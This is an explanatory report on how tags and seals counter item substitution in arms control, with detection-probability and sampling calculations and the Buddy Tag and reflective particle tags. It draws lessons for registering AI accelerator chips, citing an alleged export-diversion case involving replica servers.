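# Tags and seals against item substitution in arms control, and what they teach for identifying AI chips

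## What item substitution is and what tags and seals do

Tags and seals are devices that help arms control inspectors decide whether an object is the one they recorded on an earlier visit. Suppose an agreement allows a country 100 mobile missiles, but the country builds 110 and paints the ten extra missiles with numbers that already belong to legal ones. Inspectors will find only numbers from the agreed list at every base, so they will not detect the violation unless they record the same number on two missiles. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) describes nearly the same case for tanks, in which an owner allowed 20,000 adds 10 per cent and paints duplicate numbers on the excess.

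Item substitution means putting another object in the place of a declared one, so that records and inspections still appear correct. It does not include hiding a missile, and tags do not help inspectors find hidden weapons. In *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (2001), the physicist Richard Garwin (not the Garwin of the tank example) called warheads that never enter the inspection system a major concern, since even a small country has room for 100 of them in mines, armouries or the basements of guarded government buildings.

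But a hidden missile needs repair and its crew needs practice, so the owner has a reason to pass it off as a legal missile and use the depots and training grounds that inspectors also visit. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), Fetter and Garwin wrote that tags cannot reveal a secret stockpile but can stop its owner from mixing it with the legal force. The owner then has to build a second, covert system for assembly, testing, repair and storage, which costs more and creates more chances of an accident that reveals the cheating.

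A treaty-limited item is an object whose number, location or use an agreement restricts. The inspected party, or host, holds the items, and the inspecting party checks them. In a treaty between two nuclear powers, each state is both. The number of items can be very large. When Fetter and Garwin wrote in 1990, negotiators were discussing an agreement on conventional forces in Europe that might have covered more than 140,000 of them in 21 countries.

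### Tags, seals and the first record

A tag is a pattern, number or device that identifies one item. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed several tags for treaties. One of its papers, Tolk's *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, distinguishes the pattern from the means of attaching it to the item. An adversary can attack either. People may add the pattern, as with a painted number or a patch of clear plastic containing randomly placed reflective flakes (a reflective particle tag), or the item may already have one, such as the arrangement of fibres in the wall of a fibreglass canister.

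American interest in tags grew as arms treaties moved from banning weapons to limiting their number. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994), a report to the US Defense Nuclear Agency, contrasts the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), which eliminated entire classes of weapon, with the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which left each side an agreed number. One sighting of a missile is enough to show a violation of a complete ban, but under a numerical limit the inspector has to know whether that missile is one of the permitted ones. So the agency wanted a unique identifier that was hard to counterfeit or transfer to another item and would show evidence of tampering.

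Every tag depends on enrolment, the first recording of an item's identity, against which inspectors compare all later readings. Smartt's *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (2014) describes a handheld reader whose computer stores images taken when the tag is attached to the item. Software later compares new images with the stored ones. A match is evidence that the inspector is looking at the same tag that was enrolled, but no later reading can show whether the item was what its owner declared at enrolment.

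A seal shows whether anyone has opened a closure, but does not prevent opening. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on seals to learn whether someone has opened a container between visits. According to DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, the agency is concerned that an intruder could bypass a seal and repair it, or counterfeit it. According to Garwin, a tag shows the claimed identity of an item, and a seal gives assurance, without great effort, that the item is still there.

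The division is less clean in practice, because someone can swap the seal itself for a similar one. Tolk calls the substitution of identical components one of the easiest ways to defeat seals, secure containers and inspection instruments. Sandia addressed this problem in one of its own seals by putting a reflective particle tag on the seal's body. Seals may also work poorly even when nobody swaps them. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, judged that most seals of the time were highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, and that sophisticated technology did not automatically make them better.

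### Four routes of substitution

An inspected party can try to pass off its ten extra missiles as legal in four ways: counterfeit, transfer, relay and contents swap. Each needs its own countermeasure.

In counterfeiting, the inspected party copies genuine tags and attaches the copies to the extra missiles. The countermeasure is a pattern that the inspected party can't reproduce with the time and money it has. Tolk therefore starts by asking how much it would spend on each copy (for some systems, he thinks, as much as several million dollars) and how long it will have the tag to itself. A fairly simple tag is enough under constant, reliable supervision, but a missile tag stays in the inspected party's hands for years and so needs much stronger protection.

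In a transfer, the inspected party moves genuine tags from one item to another. Suppose the inspectors finish at one base and announce that they will visit another. The inspected party could then take ten tags off missiles at the first base and attach them to the ten extra missiles at the second. Fetter and Garwin point out that a tag need not be impossible to remove, as long as removing it leaves an obvious sign. Making the tag's pattern impossible to copy does not prevent a transfer, because the tags being moved are genuine.

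The tag also has to be on the right part. If it is on a tank's fender, the owner can unbolt the fender and move it from tank to tank to get each one through inspection, so the tag would go on the turret, which is expensive and hard to hide. Similarly, a car's licence plate comes off with a screwdriver, so the car also has a number on its engine block or frame.

A relay becomes a serious danger when inspectors read tags from a distance. A train could carry a missile without a valid tag past an automatic reader beside the track. The host's equipment would forward the reader's query to a genuine tag somewhere else and send back the correct answer. The genuine tag would still be on its own missile, and nobody would have copied it. An inspector with direct access to the tag can rule this out fairly easily. For remote reading, Fetter and Garwin suggest that the tag include coded information about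 place and time in its answer.

In a contents swap, the host replaces what is inside a tagged container and leaves the tag untouched, so the tag still reads correctly however good it is. Mobile missiles usually travel in canisters, and aerodynamics probably rule out a permanent tag on the missile, so the obvious place for the tag is the canister. The host could open the canister, take out the legal missile and put in an undeclared one, which can then enter declared facilities under a genuine tag. The host could also send the legal missile to a secret site and return the canister to the repair depot empty or with a decoy inside.

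The inspecting party needs a seal on the canister, or something that works like one, to guard against this route. Fetter and Garwin describe Richard Garwin's idea of enclosing the canister in a mesh made of one continuous optical fibre. Cutting the fibre interrupts a beam of light, and the tag's electronics record the break. They expected sealing to be a burden, because it would almost certainly require people on site and would probably complicate maintenance.

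However well it is designed, a seal also cannot show what was in the canister when it was closed. If the canister held a decoy at enrolment, an intact seal shows only that the decoy is still there, so someone has to measure the contents at least once. Garwin considers a container whose owner declares that it holds a nuclear warhead of a certain type, and argues that checking only for a minimum mass of plutonium is too coarse. If some warheads contain 4 kilograms and others 6, the threshold has to be below 4, and an owner who managed to rebuild a 6-kilogram warhead with 4 kilograms could sell the other 2 and still pass.

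He put more trust in comparing the item's detailed radiation pattern with that of a reference item. In measurements with a Sandia system on 15 objects, eight of them pits (the cores of nuclear warheads), this method told all the objects apart except two pits of almost identical design. The reference item stays with the inspected party because its details are secret, so the inspecting party has to be sure that nobody has altered it since both sides prepared it together.

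### Nine requirements for a tagging system

Fetter and Garwin's 1989 chapter lists nine characteristics that any tagging system should have. Three concern substitution, and most of the others are there because the host must accept the tag on its weapons.

| Requirement, in plain words | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can copy a tag without detection. | Against substitution (counterfeit) |
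| 2. Nobody can "spoof" the system, that is, make it register a valid tag where there is none. | Against substitution (relay) |
| 3. Nobody can move a tag to another weapon without the inspecting party's knowledge. | Against substitution (transfer) |
| 4. The system does not help the inspecting party to locate weapons in real time. | Protects the host |
| 5. The tag reveals only the information that verification requires. | Protects the host |
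| 6. The system is extremely reliable and very rarely raises a false alarm. | Keeps results credible |
| 7. The tag's size and power needs do not impair the weapon. | Keeps the weapon usable |
| 8. The tag withstands heat, cold, vibration, humidity, radiation and some abuse. | Keeps the tag readable |
| 9. The system is not excessively costly. | Keeps it affordable |

None of the nine points specifically covers swapping a canister's contents. Fetter and Garwin discuss that elsewhere in the chapter, when they consider where to put the tag and whether to seal the canister. The omission is defensible in a list about tags, but a designer who followed only the nine points would leave the canister open to a swap.

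The ban on revealing a weapon's location exists because countries build mobile missiles to survive an attack by staying hidden. A radio beacon on each missile would make counting easy, but it could also guide incoming warheads. The ban on surplus information is broader, since a host may not want a tag to reveal, for example, that few of its weapons are ready for use.

These protections conflict with the ones that prevent substitution. A tag can counter a relay by including its location and the time in its response, but the owner of a mobile missile wants to keep that location secret. A short-range infrared link, which inspectors could use from a few tens of metres away, eases the conflict because an attacker could not home in on it.

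Secrecy about the tag itself causes a similar problem. The host will want to know everything about a foreign device on its missiles, but full disclosure makes the device easier to copy. Fetter and Garwin suggest that the inspecting party supply twice as many tags as needed and that the two sides pick half at random to dismantle. The host could then satisfy itself that the tags contain no cameras, explosives or homing devices. It could not rule out every hidden feature, which Fetter and Garwin consider an advantage because some subtle secret features make counterfeiting harder.

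A false acceptance means accepting a wrong tag as genuine, and a false rejection, or false alarm, means judging a genuine tag to be wrong. False alarms damage trust between parties who are both keeping to the agreement. If they are common, a real violation can be mistaken for another false alarm, and Fetter and Garwin warn that a host might deliberately raise the false-alarm rate before it moves illegal weapons.

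They worried least about cost and thought a few per cent of the weapons' price might be acceptable. In 1990 Fetter and Garwin calculated that tagging the 142,200 items NATO wanted to permit under the European agreement would cost about 2 billion dollars, even at 15,000 dollars a tag, the price of a new car at the time.

### AI accelerators and the case for registering them

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), which carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. A server contains several GPUs, and a large data centre holds many thousands.

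Some governments restrict who may buy these chips, so they want to keep track of them. The United States requires a licence to export advanced accelerators, and servers that contain them, to China and Hong Kong, on the ground that such hardware could add to another country's military potential. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 are among the restricted models. Researchers who study possible agreements on AI have another reason to track chips. A limit on large-scale AI training would need something physical to count, and chips are easier to count than software. A chip registry would give each accelerator an identity and record its owner and location, much as a treaty's lists do for missiles.

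Item substitution has already come up in the enforcement of these export rules. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three men diverted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, the men allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. Prosecutors say some of these replicas, labeled with serial numbers, were used again for an inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce.

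If the allegation is true, nobody had to imitate a working chip. A serial number on a label identifies the label, so a registry that recorded only those numbers could have listed every server as present. One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Another, Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

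## How tags make a limit on numbers checkable

Separate inspections cannot show whether a country with mobile weapons is keeping to a limit. Fetter and Garwin illustrated this in 1989 with an example in which inspectors visit three missile sites in one year. They count 30 missiles at the first site in January, 40 at the second in June and 50 at the third in December. The total is 120, but some of the missiles counted in January may have been moved to the second site by June and to the third by December, so the country may own only 50. If the inspectors never counted the same missile twice, it owns 120, or more if others were at a fourth site.

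Visiting every site on the same day would settle the question, but it would take many inspectors and host-country guides. It would also show the other side where every missile stands at that moment, which is what an attacker needs to know. A less demanding option is for the host to declare how many missiles stand at each site. Inspectors can then compare a site with its declared figure, but they still can't be sure they have seen everything there.

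### A ban on untagged items

With tags, inspectors can check a limit without knowing the total number of missiles. In the earlier example, a country is allowed 100 missiles and has built 110. The inspecting party makes exactly 100 tags, one for each permitted missile. Inspectors can attach the tags during a first round of visits, or let the host's staff attach them if they trust that nobody can copy a tag or move it unnoticed. From then on, any missile without a valid tag is illegal, wherever an inspector finds it. The host can move its missiles between bases, but 100 tags cover only 100 missiles, so at least ten are always untagged. An inspector who finds one of those ten has evidence that the host is over the limit.

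Fetter and Garwin describe this as turning a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. It recovers much of the advantage of the INF treaty, under which a single sighting was enough to show a violation. The sighting could come from an inspector, a satellite, or a citizen of the inspected country who wants the treaty kept. Fetter and Garwin also saw a political gain, because one untagged missile is harder to dispute than a total that comes out too high on paper. Governments tend to argue about the data behind such a total, and the doubt spreads to everything else that went into the count.

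A host that attaches its own tags might hold some back and put them on whichever missiles the inspectors are about to see. But each tag held back leaves one more missile untagged in the meantime, which raises the risk of discovery. Fetter and Garwin would still prefer tags that work only if attached soon after they are issued, or that at least show how long they have been in place.

Tags help only if the two sides agree on what they are counting. Fetter and Garwin applied the idea to soldiers, because diplomats had been discussing troop limits in Central Europe since the mid-1950s. Every six months, for example, the inspecting party would supply one identity card for each permitted soldier. The card would take a thumbprint only in the first two or three days after issue, so that several people could not share it. But an inspector might meet someone in uniform with an automatic weapon and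 no card, and the host might say he is a police officer or a customs agent. The card system cannot settle whether he counts as a soldier. Tanks are easier to classify because they have no civilian use.

### The chance of catching a violation

Fetter and Garwin's best-known calculation assumes that the host has illegally placed 100 untagged mobile missiles in a large deployment area. Four times a year, inspectors search a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the area. Because such missiles are hard to find even at close quarters, inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of finding each one in the part they search. Fetter and Garwin put the chance of discovering the violation within two years at 80 per cent.

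That figure comes from multiplying together the chances that each visit misses each missile. The chance that a visit finds any one illegal missile is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the chance that it misses is 0.998. If the host scatters its missiles independently of one another, the chance that a visit misses all 100 is 0.998^100, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. Over two years there are eight visits. The chance that all eight fail is 0.998^800, or about 0.20, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 per cent.

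This calculation doesn't depend on the number of permitted missiles. The result is the same whether the country has 100 legal missiles in the area or 1,000, because each one carries a valid tag and inspectors pass over it, though more legal missiles would mean more tags to read. Without tags, the same eight visits would give eight local counts, with the addition problem described above.

The result depends heavily on the size of the violation. With ten extra missiles instead of 100, the chance of detection in two years falls to about 15 per cent, and inspectors would need some 80 visits, or 20 years at the agreed rate, to reach 80 per cent. This would probably not trouble Fetter and Garwin, who held that a secret stock matters militarily only when it is a sizeable fraction of the permitted one. But ten missiles on top of 100 might already count as sizeable, and under a treaty with low limits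 they would.

The 80 per cent figure also depends on the host scattering its missiles. If all 100 stand close together, a visit will almost certainly find some if it searches the right 1 per cent of the area, and will find none otherwise. Eight visits then have only about an 8 per cent chance of finding any. Clustered missiles are easier for satellites to spot, so the host would be taking a different risk, but inspectors cannot rely on the 80 per cent figure when the host chooses the arrangement.

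Fetter and Garwin also calculated, in their 1990 chapter, how much harder it is to detect extra tanks if the tags are easy to copy. In their example, 20,000 permitted tanks and 2,000 extra ones with duplicate painted numbers are spread evenly across 50 sites. Each week inspectors visit two sites and read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks at each. They can prove a violation only by finding the same number at both sites in the same week, and the chance of that is about 1.4 per cent. Over a year of weekly visits, the chance rises to about 50 per cent.

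If every legal tank instead carries a tag that nobody can copy, such as a random pattern in its surface, one visit to one site has a 98 per cent chance of exposing the owner. About one tank in 11 at each site is illegal, so the chance that 40 randomly chosen tanks are all legal is (10/11)^40, or about 2 per cent. The chance of detection is much higher than with painted numbers because the inspector needs to find only one illegal tank, rather than both tanks that share a number. The 98 per cent figure again holds only if the extra tanks are spread over all the sites.

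### How many items to check

Inspectors often face the question in reverse. They are standing in front of a store full of containers, reading a good tag takes time, and they want to know how many they must check. The usual approximation is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, n is the number that inspectors choose at random to check, and d is the number of bad items, such as missiles without a valid tag, that they want to be able to detect. The inspectors accept a probability β of missing all d bad items, so β = 0.05 means a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

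If inspectors check n of N items, each bad item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If we treat the d bad items as independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start from the same relation in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, and their method is consistent with the one the IAEA uses to check nuclear material. In those checks, a bad item is one from which someone has removed material, and d is the number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain the quantity that concerns the agency.

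Suppose inspectors can draw any of the 110 missiles at random, with N = 110, d = 10 and β = 0.05. The tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so n = 110 × (1 − 0.741) = 28.5, which rounds up to 29. By checking about a quarter of the missiles, inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten untagged ones.

The independence assumption is slightly wrong, because each escape slightly lowers the chance of the next. An exact calculation for this case gives 28. Krieger and Burr showed in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that in all cases relevant to the IAEA's work, the exact answer is the same as the agency's or at most three smaller. The approximation therefore errs on the safe side, sometimes requiring a few unnecessary checks, which matter only when each check is expensive.

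The same formula gives these sample sizes for a 95 per cent chance of detection:

| Permitted missiles | Extra missiles without tags | Missiles to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 96 |
| 100 | 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 33 |

A force ten times as large, with the same proportion of illegal missiles, requires only four more checks. Sampling is therefore attractive for tanks, or for the thousands of accelerators in a data centre. But finding a single extra missile among 101 requires checking nearly all of them, so sampling saves little when even one extra item is serious.

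Lu and colleagues extend the calculation to instruments that can overlook a defect, and a similar correction applies to tags. If the illegal missiles carry counterfeit tags, and a reading exposes a counterfeit only four times in five, inspectors need 36 checks instead of 29. If a reading exposes a counterfeit only one time in five, no sample is large enough, because even reading all 110 tags would give inspectors only an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten.

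The formula also requires that every item is equally likely to be selected. This is nearly true in a locked store. It is not true of a missile force spread over many bases that inspectors visit one at a time, because the host can keep all ten extra missiles at one base and hope that the inspectors choose another.

### What the host does when an inspection would find something

These probabilities apply only if the host lets the inspectors in. A host with untagged missiles at a base has a strong reason to delay the visit or refuse it on some pretext. Fetter and Garwin think it unlikely that an inspector would ever find an untagged missile on site, since the inspected party controls access to the evidence. They also see a paradox, because once tags are in use the world may come to accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating, and then a host could avoid being proved a cheat by never letting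 anyone see an untagged missile.

In practice the inspecting party would have to act on weaker signs, such as a refused visit, missiles secretly leaving a base just before a visit, or marks of tampering on a tag. Fetter and Garwin reply that the tags have at least forced the host to behave suspiciously, since a host without tags could admit the inspectors and let them count. They add that untagged missiles need special handling at all times, so more people in the country learn of the violation, and one of them may reveal it. These are reasonable points, but they concern deterrence and are much harder to quantify than the 80 per cent.

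Tags do not help inspectors find a stockpile that never comes near a declared base. At most, they make it harder to maintain. Fetter and Garwin conceded that even this effect is weaker for tanks. A complete ban prevents crews from training openly on the forbidden weapon, but under a limit they can practise on the legal tanks while the untagged ones sit in a warehouse until shortly before a war. They expected missiles to be harder to leave in storage, since missiles probably need servicing more often.

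### Protecting the host's secrets

A tag with its own serial number lets the inspecting party follow one missile for years. If inspectors saw that missile 47 had been at a repair depot three times, they could draw conclusions about how reliable that type of missile is. The host may find this unacceptable even if the tag contains no transmitter.

One answer is a device that reads the whole identity but displays only "yes" or "no". Fetter and Garwin suggest putting a piece of sealed equipment or a neutral party between the tag and the inspector, which would certify that the tag is valid without disclosing which one it is. The host then has to believe that the device stores nothing, and the inspecting party has to believe that it doesn't show "yes" for everything.

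Another answer is to make all the tags identical. The host could then destroy a few tags to learn the codes of all the others, so each tag would have to erase its secrets under any kind of intrusion. Fetter and Garwin thought this might be possible but clearly regarded it as harder than using distinct tags. A host that destroys a distinct tag gains little, because the codes it learns belong only to that tag. The simplest electronic tag in their account has a serial number and answers each query with a secret number that it then deletes, so the host cannot use a recording of the exchange to make a copy.

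Lists of tagged items need similar protection. If an agreement sets separate limits for several zones, inspectors need to know which tanks belong in which zone, but the host does not want to reveal how its army is deployed. Fetter and Garwin imagined a neutral judge who holds the list and answers only questions such as whether tank number 1197 may be in zone 11. They expected cryptography to replace the judge but did not work out how.

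One way to do it is with hashed declarations, which *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) names among the possible techniques for warheads. A hash is a short code that a computer derives from a text, and nobody can recover the text from the code. The host writes a line for each tank with its number and zone, adds a long random number to the line, and gives the inspecting party only the hash of each line. When inspectors meet tank 1197, the host discloses its line, and they compute the hash and compare it with the one they were given. The other lines remain secret, and the host cannot rewrite one undetected after the inspectors have arrived, because its hash would change.

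The host also has to trust the tags, and it can protect itself well by getting twice as many as it needs and dismantling a random half. Suppose the inspecting party supplies 200 tags for 100 missiles and has hidden a homing device in ten of them. Each of the ten has about an even chance of being dismantled, so the chance that all ten escape examination is about (1/2)^10, or one in a thousand. A single rigged tag would escape half the time, but it would endanger only one missile.

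Disclosing a tag's full design makes the tag easier to copy, but Fetter and Garwin thought it would benefit the inspecting party too, because if the tag revealed a violation, that party could publish the evidence without giving away a secret method.

### Tags that inspectors read from a distance

Countries don't want foreign inspectors on their missile bases, so Fetter and Garwin also looked at tags that could be checked remotely. The simplest is a radio beacon, which satellites could locate but which could also guide an attack. Letting the host turn off the beacons in a crisis would not help much, because doing so might look like preparation for war, and the other side might feel pressure to strike while it still knew roughly where the missiles were.

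They preferred beacons that transmit rarely and at random. If each beacon sends one signal every ten days and the host moves its missiles every day, the other side knows the current position of only a tenth of them. In a second variant, the tag has no beacon. It records its position from a navigation system, rounds it to a square on a map, and reports it some days later, after the missile has moved.

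Neither variant detects an untagged missile. To find one, somebody has to photograph a missile at a place and time that no tag recorded, and a careful cheater avoids being photographed. Fetter and Garwin conceded that discovery would probably depend on accidents, such as the crash of a train carrying secret missiles. A tag that recorded the wrong square would also make a legal missile look like a violation.

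A third proposal places tag readers at points that missiles have to pass, such as a railway junction. Scales or an X-ray machine beside the track would detect wagons that could be carrying a missile, and a reader would check them for a valid tag. If there is none, the host must show what is in the wagon. The trackside sensors detect possible missiles, as satellites do in the other two schemes, so this scheme can catch an untagged missile if it travels on the railway.

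The alternative to tagging missiles in the deployment areas was to fence the areas. Fetter and Garwin estimated that ten areas with 100 missiles each would have a total perimeter of at least 2,000 kilometres. They put instrumented fencing at perhaps a million dollars a kilometre, which brings the cost to billions. For areas that large, even an imperfect tag looks cheap by comparison if it can be read from a distance.

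### The Buddy Tag

The least intrusive option for the host is to put the tag next to the weapon instead of attaching it. Sandia developed this idea in the early 1990s as the Buddy Tag, a box roughly the size of a briefcase. Jordan gives three reasons for keeping the tag separate in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*. Attaching a tag and reading it later requires direct access to a major part of the missile, which is difficult when the missile is in a silo or a climate-controlled canister. The host may fear that a foreign device on the missile could interfere with it or help to target it. An attached tag also identifies each individual missile, with the consequences for secrecy described above.

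The inspecting party issues one Buddy Tag for each permitted missile, and the host keeps the tags near the missiles, or even together in a shielded room on the same site. When the inspecting party announces a visit, the site goes into a stand-down, and the host may not move missiles or tags in or out. The inspectors then count the missiles and the tags, check that every tag is genuine and shows no sign of tampering, and use its motion sensor and clock to determine whether it has been moved since the announcement. If there are fewer tags than missiles, the host has violated the limit.

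Glaser and colleagues give the example of a state that declares 50 warheads but has 60, stored at two sites. It receives 50 tags, so ten warheads are always untagged. Once the inspectors have named a site, the state can't move tags there from the other site, because the sensors would record the journey. But it can tag every warhead at site A in advance and keep all ten untagged warheads at site B, so that inspectors who visit A find nothing wrong. On a single random visit, the inspectors then have a one in two chance of finding the untagged warheads, and with 20 sites the chance could be one in 20. Repeated visits raise it, as in the missile example.

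#### Detecting movement

The system depends on a sensor that can detect very slow, careful movement without raising an alarm when a lorry drives past, because an accusation of cheating is serious. Jordan's prototype had three accelerometers at right angles. Software integrated each signal twice, filtered out frequencies below about 0.01 cycles per second (gravity and temperature drift) and above about 1 cycle per second, and combined the three results into a single number. If that number exceeded a threshold, it triggered an alarm.

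Jordan's team then recorded noise that might interfere with it. They drove a 60,000-pound truck over a speed bump about four feet from the box and had a locomotive pass 12 feet from it at 45 miles an hour. After processing, an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity still stood out clearly from both. Jordan believed that not even a state could move the box more gently than that. The team had not yet built the other parts of the tag or let a hostile team attack it.

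A quarter of a century later, Sandia and Princeton University took up the idea again, this time for nuclear warheads, in a $150,000 project. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype built from a hobbyist computer, a commercial motion sensor and batteries that last a little over a day. Its light shows green if nobody has moved the tag during the agreed period and red if somebody has. The tag was meant to raise an alarm if it moved more than one metre, but not if it moved less than 0.75 metres.

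DeLand and colleagues call those distances somewhat arbitrary. The experts who reviewed the project, including Jordan, had doubts and recommended returning to a requirement based on acceleration, as in the original, and monitoring rotation as well. One suggestion was to replace motion sensing with a satellite navigation receiver costing less than 20 dollars. The receiver's error of a few metres would not matter, since a tag brought from another site would have travelled many kilometres. The prototype's motion sensor and enclosure each cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot for a treaty that might need thousands of tags.

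The prototype was built for demonstration, and as of 2017 an exercise with several tags and a full analysis of its vulnerabilities had yet to be done. A later article, *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, describes indoor and outdoor tests of a new version of the motion sensor, built from parts that are not subject to export controls.

Warheads are also harder to handle than missiles because they fit into many more buildings, so inspectors would need access to far more rooms. Keeping warheads from leaving the site during the stand-down is equally important and difficult, but the project did not address that problem. The treaty would also need a rule for warheads that are on the road when the inspectors call, since their tags will have moved by the time they arrive.

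#### A number without an identity

DeLand and colleagues compare the Buddy Tag to a passport, though it has no name or photograph, since any tag can stand for any warhead. They deliberately relax one of the nine requirements in Fetter and Garwin's list, which forbids moving a tag from one weapon to another. Between inspections the host may regroup tags and warheads, as long as each site has enough tags. The tag's own identity still matters. To keep the host from making extra tags, the 2017 design puts a hard-to-copy pattern on the box, which identifies the box but not the warhead.

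Some critics asked what tagging adds to a declaration of how many warheads are at each site. DeLand and colleagues answer that a count matching a declaration gives no information about the total, while a tag on every warhead is independent evidence that those warheads belong to the permitted stock. Tags might also replace the declaration. In their example, inspectors find warheads they did not expect at a site, perhaps there for maintenance. The inspectors accept them as legal because each has a tag, and the host never has to disclose how it distributes its weapons.

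The tags do not verify what the tagged objects contain. The host could replace a real warhead with a mock-up at any time, and the inspectors would still find 50 objects and 50 genuine tags that nobody has moved. Glaser (2021), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, states that the concept does not address this case. The host would gain most from a swap when the limit falls, because it could scrap mock-ups, hand back their tags and keep the real warheads, unless the inspectors separately check what it is dismantling.

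DeLand and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that a warhead removed in this way is no longer part of the legal stock, so the host has to hide and maintain it separately. This is the usual argument about secret stockpiles, and it is no stronger here than elsewhere. The second is to seal the containers so that nobody can open them without an inspector present, which could disrupt the host's work. The third is to measure a random sample of the objects to confirm that they are warheads. That would address the problem directly, but it would bring back some of the close access to warheads that the Buddy Tag was meant to avoid.

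## Random patterns as fingerprints: reflective particle tags and their rivals

The detection rates in the last section hold only if nobody can copy the tag. Sandia's candidate was the reflective particle tag, a patch of clear plastic with thousands of tiny reflective flakes in it. In 1989 the United States demonstrated it to the Soviet delegation at the START talks, although Hill and colleagues recount that it was not yet ready for production.

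The design follows from four rules about copying, which Tolk credits to Don Bauder, who began the work at Sandia. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design, and counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently done so with the holograms on credit cards. A forger can reproduce any surface feature, at least at magnifications practical in the field, and can also reproduce any flat pattern, however complicated. The hardest thing to copy is a three-dimensional pattern that arose by chance.

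A random pattern follows no design, so even its maker could not produce a second one, and inspectors have no standard to check it against. They must record each tag when they attach it, keep the record for years and bring a reader on every visit. Tolk calls this the main drawback of random patterns. Where the stakes are lower, he prefers holograms, which an inspector can check by eye.

### From wet resin to a score

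In the 1990 version, the person applying the tag marked out a strip about 7 by 2 centimetres on the missile's surface, daubed on a mixture of acrylic resin and crushed hematite, and hardened it with a portable ultraviolet lamp. Hematite is an iron ore, and the variety used breaks into flat, shiny, irregular flakes. A clear coat protected the tag. Printed marks on the strip let later inspectors put the reader back in the same place.

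Each flake acts as a small mirror set at a random angle. When a lamp shines from one side, only the flakes at the right angle reflect its light into the camera, and the rest stay dark. Tolk compares the result to a starry sky. A lamp in another position lights up other flakes and produces a different pattern. The reader photographed the tag under each of 20 small lamps, lit one at a time, and those 20 pictures were the tag's enrolment record.

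At a later inspection, someone lines up the reader with the printed marks and takes 20 new pictures. The reader has to be within about a millimetre of its old position, because the pattern of reflections changes considerably any further away. Some early readers used instant cameras, and experienced operators matched the prints very reliably by picking out the same constellations of reflections. But they could not always tell whether a constellation had shifted slightly, as it would in a careful forgery.

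Sandia therefore gave the comparison to a computer. For each lamp, the software keeps only the brightest 1 per cent of the picture, which removes the background. It lines up the new picture with the old one, tries small shifts and rotations, and keeps the best match score. Dropping the background also saved storage, which mattered in 1990. A full set of 20 pictures took nearly 5 megabytes, about an eighth of the reader's hard disk, while the reduced set fitted on a floppy disk.

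The score is

score = 100 × Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a is the brightness of a pixel in the old picture, b is the brightness of the same pixel in the new one, and Σ is the sum over all pixels in the area both pictures cover. The score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the two pictures' brightness values, treated as vectors. The score is 100 if the two pictures have the same pattern and 0 if they have no bright pixel in common.

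A simplified picture of a tag might have only four pixels, with brightness 200, 0, 100, 0. If the lamp is half as bright the next time, the picture reads 100, 0, 50, 0, and the score is still 100. If the reader is slightly out of place and the picture reads 150, 50, 100, 0, the score is 96. A different tag that reads 0, 200, 0, 100 scores 0.

Sandia's software subtracted one picture from the other and measured how much light was left. When both pictures have the same overall brightness, this is equivalent to comparing them by their cosine, because the sum of the squared differences equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

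Each reading produces 20 scores, one per lamp, and the software takes their median. The median changes little if glare or a faulty lamp spoils a few of the pictures.

### Where to set the threshold

A second reading of the right tag never scores exactly 100, so inspectors need a threshold below which they reject a tag. Suppose that readings of the right tag average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, that readings of other tags average 5 with a standard deviation of 5, and that both follow a bell curve. With a threshold of 40, the right tag fails about once in 740 readings, and another tag passes about once in 800 billion. With a threshold of 25, the right tag fails only about once in 300,000 readings, but another tag passes about once in 30,000.

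The Defense Nuclear Agency wanted both errors to occur less than once in a million readings. Hill and colleagues calculated the error rates for two thresholds:

| Threshold for the median score | Right tag rejected | Other tag accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 3 × 10²¹ |
| 41.2 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁸ |

They chose 20.6. Inspectors who read 100 tags four times a year for ten years make 4,000 readings. At the higher threshold, they would expect to accuse an honest host about four times. At the lower threshold, the chance of any false accusation is about 0.4 per cent.

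The rates for accepting the wrong tag were calculated, since they are too small for anyone to have observed. The rate for rejecting the right tag, one in a million, was also calculated. To confirm it by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, inspectors would need about three million readings without a false rejection.

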